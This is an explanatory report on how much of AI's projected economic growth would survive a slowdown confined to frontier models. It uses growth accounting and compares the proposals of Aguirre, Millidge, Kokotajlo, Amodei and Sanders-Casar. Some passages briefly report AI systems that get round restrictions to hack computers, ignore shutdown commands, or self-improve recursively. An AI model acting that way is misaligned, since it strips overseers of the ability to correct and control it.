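# How much of AI's economic growth would survive a slowdown limited to frontier systems

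## What a frontier slowdown leaves running, and how growth is counted

A frontier slowdown is a rule or agreement that stops or slows the development of AI models more capable than today's best, while allowing other AI work to continue. People would still use existing models, adapt them to new tasks and build specialised systems. Supporters want such a rule because they regard the most capable systems as the most dangerous. Its cost to the economy is hard to estimate because economists disagree about how much growth AI would bring even without restrictions.

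If no developer anywhere trained a model stronger than today's best from tomorrow onwards, the economic loss by 2030 or 2045 would be the gap between the resulting economy and one in which better models kept arriving. Charlie Guthmann asked nearly the same question in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (2026), having seen no great analysis of it, and listed what could continue. Teams could still fine-tune existing models, training them a little further for particular uses; Guthmann imagines a yearly allowance of perhaps a hundredth of the original computing effort. They could also improve the harness, the software that gives a model tools and steps to follow, run models more cheaply, and reorganise companies around them. Diffusion, the spread of existing technology into actual use, would continue too.

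### Frontier, narrow, tool and autonomous

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, whatever their design. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a working definition on its *Our mission* page that covers models that outperform all others in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Both thresholds rise as models improve. Non-frontier AI is everything below the threshold, including general models that were at the frontier a year earlier.

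Lawmakers have tended to prefer fixed lines. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. The choice matters economically because a moving line frees last year's best model from restriction, while a fixed line permanently restricts it and every later model of the same size.

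Breadth is separate from rank. Narrow AI serves one domain, such as protein structure or driving, while general AI handles many kinds of task, including some its developers never trained it for. Tool AI, whether narrow or general, assists a person who directs and checks its work. Autonomous AI, or an agent, carries out long tasks without a person directing each step. Economists make a related distinction between augmentation, where AI makes a worker faster or better at a task, and automation, where AI does the task in the worker's place. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people.

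*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates autonomy and generality on separate scales from 0 to 5, and its ratings show that the two are only loosely related. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, because it drives without a human at the wheel but can only drive. The 2022 version of ChatGPT gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a browser gets 3 for both. The paper does not rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but a classification reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists it as a superhuman narrow system.

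Four examples show the policy implications. The last two columns compare a rule that bans training any system stronger than today's best with a rule that, read literally, permits only tools.

| System | Breadth | Who directs the work | At the frontier? | Under a frontier pause | Under a tools-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Narrow | A person | No | Continues | Continues |
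| Driverless car | Narrow | The system | No | Continues | Stops |
| Newest chat assistant | General | A person | Yes | Continues, with no stronger successor | Continues, and may get stronger |
| Last year's coding agent | General | The system, for long stretches | No longer | Continues | Stops |

A tools-only rule is stricter than a frontier pause for existing coding agents. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, give the example of Anthropic's Claude Code, which reads and changes files itself when a programmer hands it a job such as debugging. A frontier pause would leave last year's version in service because it has fallen behind the frontier, but a tools-only rule would withdraw it because it is built on a general model and works autonomously. A frontier pause is the stricter rule for chat assistants, since a tools-only rule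 would let developers train a far stronger one provided that a person stayed in charge of its work.

A frontier pause also does not hold autonomy at its current level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and software that people build onto it, and Guthmann's list leaves that work untouched. Agents could therefore keep taking on longer jobs for some time after the last permitted training run, though nobody knows how much longer those jobs could get.

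Some proposals fit neither column. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes restricting systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which would clearly allow driverless cars. Estimates also need to be matched to the rule they describe. The research organisation RAND has simulated two worlds up to 2045, one with narrow assistive systems and one with autonomous agents. The comparison between them applies directly to a tools-only rule but only indirectly to a frontier pause.

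### Output, productivity, and two kinds of gain

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technology, is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Economists calculate TFP growth by subtracting the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment account for. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, assumes that without AI, US GDP would grow by 2 percent a year and TFP by 1 percent.

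Their middle scenario for 2030 shows how AI enters the accounts. AI can affect 30 percent of the economy's labour tasks, weighted by pay. Firms actually use it on 40 percent of the occasions when those tasks come up. Each time, it lowers the cost by 0.45 log points, or about 36 percent. Labour earns 60 percent of national income. The gain in TFP is roughly the product of the four numbers:

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, or about 3 percent.

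GDP in the same scenario ends up 8.3 percent above the path without AI. It rises more than TFP because automation shifts work from people to machines, and investors supply more machines. So two estimates of AI's effect can differ by a factor of more than two just because one reports TFP and the other GDP. Of the factors in the multiplication, a frontier slowdown would mostly affect the range of tasks and the saving on each, which stronger models increase. The 40 percent reflects how widely AI is adopted, which can rise without stronger models.

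A level gain is a one-time rise in output, while a growth-rate gain is a lasting rise in the speed at which output grows. The two look alike while a level gain is arriving. If AI makes the economy 10 percent larger and the improvement takes ten years to spread, annual growth is about 1 point higher for those ten years and then drops back. The economy stays 10 percent larger than it would have been without AI, but the gap stops widening. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while households and factories were installing it and stopped doing so once everybody had one. With a lasting extra 5 points of growth a year, the ratio of the faster economy to the slower one doubles about every 14 years for as long as the extra growth lasts.

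Here are the two cases beside an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, with output today set at 100.

| | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No gain from AI | 122 | 149 |
| 10 percent level gain, spread over the first ten years | 134 | 163 |
| Lasting extra 5 points a year | 197 | 387 |

Data seldom show whether a gain is a one-time rise in the level of output or a permanent rise in its growth rate. Syverson (2026) calculates that if US productivity growth rose from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, GDP per head would be 7 percent higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. That is substantial but has precedents, since productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year in the boom of 1995 to 2004. Ten years of such figures would be equally consistent with a 7 percent level gain that was about to end and with the first decade of permanently faster growth.

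A general purpose technology, such as electricity, falls between the light bulb and permanent acceleration. Baily and colleagues identify it by wide adoption, knock-on inventions, and continual improvement of the core technology, which renews the cycle of adoption. This produces one level gain after another and keeps growth high for decades. A frontier slowdown would slow that improvement without necessarily ending it. Chips could keep getting better and running costs could keep falling, but the slowdown would cut off the supply of more capable models on which later rounds of adoption might depend.

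Transformative growth means growth several times the historical rate of about 2 percent a year. Economists call it explosive when it reaches 20 to 30 percent.

### The share of gains kept

People who argue about slowdowns often say that one would keep "most" of AI's benefits, or almost none. A ratio makes the statement exact. The share of gains kept is the extra output that AI yields under a slowdown, divided by the extra output it would yield without one, at a stated date:

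share kept = (output with the slowdown − output without AI) ÷ (output with unrestricted AI − output without AI)

The share of AI's gains that survives a slowdown can depend on the year in which it is measured. Suppose that a slowdown leaves the economy with the 10 percent level gain in the table, and that unrestricted AI would have added the lasting 5 points to annual growth. The share kept is 16 percent in year 10 and 6 percent in year 20, even though the slowed economy still has its full 10 percent gain. If the stronger models would have needed five years of development and installation before they added anything, the share would be 100 percent for those five years and fall only afterwards.

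The share of AI's growth that survives a slowdown depends at least as much on the unrestricted path, which nobody has observed. Korinek and colleagues have three scenarios for 2030, in which AI makes GDP 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would otherwise be. They attach no probabilities to these and do not model a slowdown, but their figures can illustrate the point. Suppose GDP in 2030 under a slowdown is 1.6 percent above the path without AI. That is all of the gain from AI if unrestricted development would have produced the modest scenario, 19 percent of it if the middle one, and 5 percent if the extreme one. An advocate and a critic of the slowdown could therefore agree on every detail of the slowed economy and still report very different shares, because they assume different unrestricted paths.

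*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) collects forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth over the next decade. It compares the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.71 percent with Anton Korinek's scenarios of up to 18 percent and gives the difference as 25-fold. But Acemoglu's number is a ten-year total and Korinek's is an annual rate, so the true gap is well over 200-fold. This mistake is easy to make, so it is worth checking whether any given figure describes a level or a rate.

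Survey forecasts are near the low end. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.0 percent in typical medium-run official and private forecasts. When asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, respondents expected growth of 3.5 percent by 2050, according to the study's own summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). If these forecasts are right, even unrestricted AI would not bring transformative growth, so there would be none for a slowdown to prevent.

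GDP counts what people pay for. Korinek and colleagues leave out AI's value in household production because it lies largely outside GDP, so free, competent help with a tax form or a child's homework adds little to their estimates. Medical advances can also raise welfare much more than GDP, since a cheap cure may be worth far more to patients than it adds to sales. A slowdown that spared medical AI could therefore keep a larger share of welfare than of GDP, and one that delayed a cure could keep a smaller share. Korinek and colleagues also omit catastrophic risks, which a slowdown is meant to reduce, and any loss of GDP has to be weighed against that reduction.

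### Two claims that can both be true

Advocates of a limited slowdown claim that non-frontier and narrow AI would keep most of the gains. Beren (2026) argues in *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* that a pause aimed only at AI that improves AI could even speed up other technology for a while, by freeing money and computing power for fields such as biology and materials. A July 2026 column in Semafor argues that, with enough data centres, current capabilities would support years of innovation and growth if frontier development stopped today. Aguirre makes the strongest claim, offering "all of the benefits without the risks" in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, provided AI remains a human tool.

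Critics of a slowdown claim that transformative growth needs general, autonomous AI, so a slowdown would give up the largest gains. The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, for example, argues that stopping AI would shut off the source of nearly all growth, much as a pause on electricity in 1880 would have held back most other technologies. It relies on simple growth models, which predict that AI able to substitute for human labour will raise growth rates tenfold or more. This argument is about stopping AI altogether. It applies to a frontier slowdown only if the remaining systems cannot substitute for human labour, which needs separate evidence.

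The two claims conflict only if they refer to the same date. Existing and specialised systems might supply most of what AI would otherwise add to the economy by 2030, but only a small fraction of what it would add by 2045. Beren concedes that progress under a pause would eventually fall below the unrestricted pace. How soon that happens depends on when transformative growth would otherwise have begun. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP is already growing by 15 percent a year in 2030, so the critics' objection would apply almost immediately to a slowdown that began now. In their modest scenario, AI is adding less than half a percentage point to growth by then, and the objection might not apply for decades, if ever.

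## Proposals that claim to keep most of the benefits

How much of AI's growth an economy would keep depends on what a slowdown restricts, and the best-known proposals restrict different things. Anthony Aguirre would forbid systems that combine certain traits. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who writes as Beren, would forbid AI that makes better AI but allow all other AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors would let AI transform the economy but delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040. A bill in the US Congress and a plan from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, added two other proposed limits in the autumn of 2026.

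### A ban on a combination of traits

Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In *Keep the Future Human*, he defines AGI by autonomy, generality and intelligence. A full AGI would match or exceed the most capable people on all three. He argues that this combination makes humans so effective, and that an AI with all three would let companies replace them wholesale. The ban he proposes therefore covers the systems that critics regard as the source of transformative growth.

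Aguirre would start by limiting every model to 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations in total and 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second when running. These caps are meant to prevent superintelligence, and he accepts that a cap would have to be quite low to prevent an AGI strong enough to disrupt society. For AGI he relies mainly on liability. A developer whose system combined all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system did, even if the developer had not been careless, and in some cases individuals would face criminal charges. Developers could escape this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive. A trustworthy assistant of limited ability would qualify, as would a highly capable system that answers questions but cannot act. Licensing would follow once governments had set up an agency to run it.

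Aguirre hopes that companies facing such penalties would hold off on full AGI until they could make it controllable. The economic effect would then depend partly on how cautious their lawyers were, since a company might also hold back an agent that falls short of AGI for fear that a court would class it as AGI.

When he wrote in March 2025, the cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations was higher than the total for any existing model. It is ten times the reporting threshold in the US executive order and a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But he also expected companies to increase their computing by orders of magnitude within several years, and at that rate the largest models of late 2026 would be near or over the cap. Companies seldom publish the totals, so outsiders have to estimate them. Whether a model exceeds the cap matters even if it was trained before the rule took effect,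 because the cap applies to the computing behind any output. A cap that would have cost the economy nothing at first in 2025 might therefore take some of the newest models out of service today.

The speed limit is also generous. By Aguirre's rough conversion, it equals the speed of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working on one system, and a cluster running that fast would use up the training allowance in about four months. Because the limit covers a connected system, it would presumably restrict a huge team of cooperating agents well before it affected separate copies of a model serving separate customers.

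Capability would keep rising under a fixed cap. Aguirre cites evidence that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for general models, after five years developers could build within the cap what would take about 100 times as much computing today. He concludes that governments might have to lower the cap. The economy would keep benefiting from those efficiency gains under a fixed cap, but a falling cap would take away that source of improvement. It is therefore hard to judge how much of the benefit a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> would keep without knowing how the cap would change over time.

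Aguirre writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" of those benefits. He thinks people have barely begun to use current systems. Some of the most capable systems are narrow and need little computing. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, so no plausible cap would affect it. He sees no need for "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses" when AI tools could help the millions of existing human experts. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks the larger benefits would only be delayed, since people could still build AGI once they knew how to do it safely.

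The evidence for "surprisingly little" is thin. Aguirre cites the view of Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, that models of GPT-4's generation could by themselves power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. This is an expert's judgement, given without a calculation. Even if Webb is right, a slowdown could still lose most of the growth that unrestricted AI would have added.

Aguirre warns that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that developers may find it difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. If so, regulators would have to restrict some powerful tools to prevent people from building agents, and the economy would lose more than his definition suggests. He also expects "huge labor displacement" over a period of years even if nobody builds AGI. That would hurt the displaced workers,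 but it strengthens his claim about growth, because permitted systems would still automate a good deal of work.

His 2026 essay series, *A Better Path for AI*, has a broader target than the 2025 essay, which objected chiefly to a class of system. Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* describes the series as a case against several races, including those for automation and superintelligence, and in favour of purpose-built tools under human control. The means include liability, limits on access and international cooperation. An objection to racing to replace people also applies to weaker systems if companies use them to replace workers, and a policy that discouraged this would give up more growth than the compute caps alone.

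### A ban on AI that improves AI

Millidge's September 2026 proposal is narrower. He believes the serious danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design still better ones. He would stop developers from using AI for AI research, for designing AI hardware and for the related programming. He would also stop them from making general models more capable, and from training models in long simulated tasks that teach general strategic skill. Programmers could still use AI to write business software, mathematicians to prove conjectures and biologists to study proteins.

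The proposal depends on Millidge's view that a model's abilities come largely from the particular data and practice tasks its developers choose. On this view, progress is uneven, and regulators can hold back one ability while others advance. He expects specialised models to improve a great deal even under a cap on computing, and thinks a pause could at first speed up other fields. He gives reasons for these views but no measurements of output or growth.

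He acknowledges that his version would be harder to enforce than a pause that simply limits computing, which is hard to evade because inspectors can see a large data centre. His would need continuous monitoring of the data and practice tasks in every big training run. Developers would exploit the grey areas, for instance by arguing that exercises in machine-learning research also make a model better at biology, and could end up with a self-improving system "by accident". He thinks his rule might be easier to enforce in one respect, because it would leave AI companies with very profitable businesses, whereas a complete ban would destroy them and so give them every reason to cheat.

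Software is the hardest case because an agent needs much the same skills to build a payroll system as to build tools for training AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Regulators could police what people do with coding agents, which would still let agents build payroll systems but would require a great deal of surveillance. Or they could weaken the agents themselves, which would hurt every industry that uses software.

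The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would restrict AI systems regardless of how they are used. The bill, as quoted in Reason, lists six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics, which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of the six, whether inside a company or for customers. Millidge's proposal would stop a developer from using a coding agent to improve AI. On a literal reading, the bill would also stop an insurance company from using the same agent to update old software.

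Whether the bill would cover systems already on sale is open to interpretation. An opinion piece in Reason, hostile to the bill, cites the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, another of the six traits. By that description, the bill would outlaw current frontier models. A court might decide that automating parts of the research does not amount to automating the process. But the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so companies would probably not wait for a ruling.

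*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, also defines superintelligence broadly. The definition includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so, even if the system is not autonomous. Aguirre would allow general systems at human level, particularly if they only answer questions, but this definition could include them. Penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

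The sponsors seem to expect some advanced AI to survive. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Sanders and Casar say the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring a shutdown command, which implies that altered systems could stay in use. They make no claim in their summary about how much of AI's economic value would remain. If the broad reading is right, the law would also reverse gains that businesses have already made, which a pause on new frontier models would not do.

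In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants an AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. Casar has since shown interest in an approach closer to Millidge's. In November he told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican votes.

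### A slower pace

Amodei and Kokotajlo would let AI become far more capable but control how quickly that happens. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard, while AI went in four years from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed legislation requiring the leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block a risky training run. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

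Under his plan, existing models, narrow systems and agents would stay on the market, and frontier systems would keep improving. Five successive waits would delay the fifth generation by 10 to 15 months. If AI's economic effects otherwise followed the same course, the economy would reach each level of output about a year late. The economic effect of the power to block training is harder to estimate, because a government might never use it or might use it to impose something close to a pause.

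Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, proposes a much longer delay. His research group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026 the group published a successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it the US and China agree, with verification, to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor describes a pause of a couple of years in frontier development, while *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* emphasises a ban on runaway intelligence explosions followed by a cautious decade. During that decade researchers work on alignment, which means making AI reliably do what people intend, and governments spread the technology's power more widely.

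This is a slowdown only compared with what the authors expect otherwise. The same summary describes "economic growth roughly doubling every year" and only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. The first phrase most likely means that output doubles each year, which is growth of 100 percent and would make an economy 32 times larger in five years. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, by contrast, has growth of 15 percent a year in 2030. These figures support Kokotajlo's remark to Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers".

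Growth stays so high under Plan A because the plan lets AI replace nearly all workers, so its growth figures should not be used to support a slowdown that leaves only tools or narrow systems running. The figures also don't show that Plan A would keep most of AI's gains. If output doubled every year under the plan but would have tripled every year without it, then after five years the slowed economy would be 32 times its original size and the unrestricted one 243 times. The slowed economy would be producing about 13 percent as much as the unrestricted one. People in it would still be very rich by today's standards, and many of them might reasonably not care about the difference.

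The evidence for the plan is a detailed year-by-year scenario and its authors' reputation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) praises Kokotajlo's accuracy in forecasting the years from 2021 to 2025. That record gives some reason to trust the scenario on how AI develops, but much less reason to trust it on whether a whole economy can double in a year, which no large country's economy has done. The plan also needs a degree of international cooperation that the Semafor columnist, though sympathetic, compared to a fairy tale.

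The table sets the five proposals side by side.

| Proposal | What it stops | What it leaves | Position on lost benefits | Evidence on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Superintelligence, through compute caps; full AGI, mainly through liability | Narrow systems, passive general systems, limited assistants | Little lost; cures come later | Examples of narrow AI and one economist's judgement |
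| Millidge | AI for AI research, and more capable general models | Business software, science, specialised models | Possible short-term gain, long-term loss | Reasoning about how models learn |
| AI Futures Project | Runaway self-improvement; superintelligence until 2040 | Automation of most paid work | Enormous growth continues | A scenario |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Training runs that the government blocks; immediate use of a much stronger model to build the next | Existing AI and further frontier development | Opposes a general pause | The plan sets a delay, which is not an estimate of growth |
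| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, systems with a precursor trait, and advanced development for a time | Systems without those traits | No claim in their summary | None in their summary |

### The electricity argument

Matthew Barnett's essay comparing an AI pause with a pause on electricity in 1880 responds to people who say they support technology and growth but make a single exception for AI. He writes that "stopping AI really would be like halting technology itself," because the exception will grow as AI accounts for more of the economy's growth. If the growth models he relies on are right, AI will eventually drive the great majority of innovation and improvements in living standards.

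A frontier slowdown would be more like a rule in 1880 that limited the power of the largest generator but let engineers wire cities and invent new lamps and motors. The loss would have depended on how much of the later progress needed more powerful generators.

The economic loss from a pause also depends on when it begins. Electricity contributed almost nothing to output in 1880, so a five-year pause then would have reduced output very little while it lasted. Nearly all of the loss would have come later, through the delay to everything that depended on electric power. Barnett's point about AI's growing share likewise implies that a pause would cause a larger loss if it began when AI already accounted for more of the economy's growth.

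Barnett also weighs the dangers differently from the people he criticises. He grants that human extinction would be a new kind of risk, but notes that farming must have looked like the end of the world to hunter-gatherers, and that it did end many of their cultures. He expects AI systems to be beings whose lives matter, and he would accept the loss of the familiar world in exchange for prosperity. Someone could agree with all of his economics and still want a pause because they cared more about human survival.

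### Which disagreements are about economics

Kokotajlo and Barnett both think AI can do most human work and that growth would then be many times faster than any in history. They disagree about the danger and about how quickly to proceed. Plan A would not cut the economy off from its main source of growth, so the electricity argument applies to it only as an objection to delay. The same objection applies to Amodei's plan, but to a lesser extent, because that plan lets frontier development continue.

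Millidge agrees with Barnett that stopping self-improvement would eventually slow every other field, but he disagrees about how soon. He also thinks regulators can separate dangerous AI work from the rest. If they can, his proposal might reduce growth only slightly for some years. If a ban on AI research also degraded general coding agents, the loss would begin much sooner.

Aguirre thinks that human experts with good tools can achieve nearly everything people want from AI, whereas Barnett expects the largest gains to come from AI that replaces those experts. They also count different things as benefits. Aguirre says AI companies stand to capture a large fraction of the world's $100 trillion of annual output by eliminating labour costs, and he treats this mainly as a transfer of income and power away from workers. In a growth model, replacing workers with cheap machines raises total output,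 whoever receives the income. Two people could therefore accept the same GDP forecast and still disagree about whether Aguirre's rule gives up anything worth having.

Disputes about growth forecasts are often partly disputes about which rule a pause would impose. In a discussion of Barnett's essay, one participant predicted that if AI stopped getting more intelligent in 2027, growth would still rise comfortably above 5 percent a year as engineers adapted AI to robots, and that robots would replace at least 10 percent of manual labour by 2030 even with a pause. A sceptic doubted the 10 percent figure with or without a pause, which is a disagreement about economics and engineering. But the sceptic also pointed out that the most prominent pause proposals would restrict the supply of AI chips, which robot makers need to train their machines and to generate practice data in simulation. Robot makers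 could keep buying chips freely under Millidge's rule, but a limit on supply would force them to pay more or wait. The growth forecast would then have to come down even if the optimist were right about what robots could do.

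## Gains still to come from general models that already exist

Most of the proposals would leave today's general models in use, and their supporters think companies so far use only a small part of what those models can do. If so, an economy could keep growing for years by using existing models more. How much it could grow depends on how many tasks the models can help with, how often people use them for those tasks, and how much each use saves.

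### What the accounting implies

Korinek and colleagues built their 2030 scenarios from these quantities. The TFP multiplication shown earlier for their middle scenario, which they call substantial, has the general form

0.6 × m × d × a

Here m is the share of labour tasks that AI affects, d is the share of instances of those tasks done with AI, and a is the log cost saving on each instance done with AI. An instance is one performance of a task, such as one contract review. The formula adds up cost savings, weighting each by what the economy spends on the task, so the TFP gain is the same whether AI helps a worker or replaces one.

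| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects (m) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Instances done with AI (d) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Log gain on each (a) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP gain by the formula | 0.3 to 0.4% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

By these estimates, AI contributed to only 1.4 percent of the economy's labour tasks in mid-2026, so nearly all of its effect was still to come.

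Korinek and colleagues did not model a pause, so the calculation that follows is an illustration that borrows their formula, not one of their results. Suppose that developers stop training stronger models now, so that m stays at 0.14 and a at 0.35, the substantial scenario's value for mid-2026. Companies go on adopting AI as fast as they otherwise would, and d still reaches 0.40. The TFP gain in 2030 is then

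0.6 × 0.14 × 0.40 × 0.35 ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 percent, which is 36 percent of the gain in the substantial scenario. Now suppose that existing models can already help with 30 percent of tasks and that people have simply not begun using them for the rest. The gain is 2.5 percent, or 78 percent of the unrestricted one.

The same exercise can start from the extreme scenario, in which a is 0.45 in mid-2026 and d reaches 0.60. The shares are then much lower because stronger models would have added much more.

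| What existing models can help with | Share kept, against the substantial scenario | Share kept, against the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 14 percent of tasks | 36% | 16% |
| 30 percent of tasks | 78% | 34% |

The speed of adoption doesn't affect these percentages because d is the same with and without the pause. The share kept depends only on how far the pause lowers m and a. Slow adoption does make the loss smaller in dollars, which is why people sometimes argue that a pause would cost little, but it reduces the gain from existing models in the same proportion, so the share kept doesn't change.

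Both shares would change if the pause affected adoption. If companies lost interest without better models to look forward to, and d reached only 0.30 in the substantial case, the shares would fall to 27 and 58 percent. They would rise if AI developers, with no stronger model to build, sent their engineers to help customers use the current ones.

A pause looks somewhat milder when measured by GDP, because the extra GDP from shifting work to machines depends more on how much work AI takes over than on how much it saves per use. With the substantial scenario's numbers, Korinek and colleagues' approximate equation for output gives shares of about 42 and 91 percent if AI replaces the worker in three-quarters of its uses, as that scenario assumes. If existing models could replace the worker in only half of their uses, the shares would be about 34 and 75 percent.

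The formula also limits what existing models could ever add, because d cannot exceed 1. If a is 0.35, using AI on every suitable instance would raise TFP by 2.9 percent when m is 0.14 and by 6.3 percent when m is 0.30. Spread over 20 years, the larger gain would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. That is useful, but hardly the "20 or 30 years of remarkable growth" that Aguirre took from Michael Webb.

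Webb's prediction would need far more optimistic inputs. Suppose existing models could help with all cognitive work, which employs 62 percent of American workers, and could make each task five times cheaper. That saving matches an estimate that Anthropic researchers drew from conversations with Claude, the company's AI model. The formula then gives 60 log points, or 2.4 percentage points a year for 25 years. Even this is too high, because the tasks that AI had not made cheaper would increasingly limit output.

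The illustration may also overstate how much growth would survive a pause, because Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics and most of the ways AI could speed up the research that leads to further automation. Both would raise the unrestricted path more than the paused one.

### Observed use and actual ability

The two values of m in the illustration come from different kinds of evidence. For the mid-2026 value, Korinek and colleagues use records of what people do with Claude. They score each occupation by the share of its working time spent on tasks for which people make significant use of Claude at work. The average is 22 percent in cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work, 1 percent in all others, and 14 percent overall. They call this figure conservative because it counts assistance at half weight, ignores tasks for which few people use Claude, and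 relies on data from late 2025.

The values for 2030 (0.20, 0.30 and 0.50) are based on feasibility rather than use. They span the range of ratings in a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues of which tasks language models could speed up. The higher ratings include tasks that would first require someone to build extra software around the model, and a frontier pause would allow that work.

Ratings from 2024 concern models weaker than today's. Taken at face value, they imply that existing models could affect 30 or even 50 percent of tasks, and that much of the expected rise in m consists of people finding uses for abilities the models already have. If the true figure is 50 percent, a pause would keep 56 percent of the gain even in the extreme scenario. All of the loss would come from smaller savings on each instance.

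A rater's judgement that AI could speed up a task is weaker evidence than the experience of a company that has tried it. Some tasks are done without AI because nobody has thought of using it, and others because the model makes mistakes that take too long to find. Only the first group offers gains that existing models could still deliver. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test in which the research group gave six models some of its own real work. None met the standard it sets for employees, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of general capability. A model can fall short of that standard and still save an employee hours, so the result is only weak evidence about m. It does suggest that existing models could not yet take over such work entirely, which would limit a.

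For existing models, m is probably well above 0.14, but nobody has measured how far above. Raising m from 0.14 to 0.30 more than doubles the share of growth kept.

### Adoption so far

Most American firms do not yet use AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of firms used it from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. Adoption is higher at large firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that the 18 percent of firms using AI at the turn of the year employed 32 percent of workers. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which compiles figures from the same survey up to August, shows that about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest use AI.

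Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms have. About 41 percent of people were using generative AI for work by November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts overall adoption of generative AI at nearly 53 percent, a level it reached faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Many employees presumably use a chatbot for their own work at firms that would tell the Census Bureau they do not use AI.

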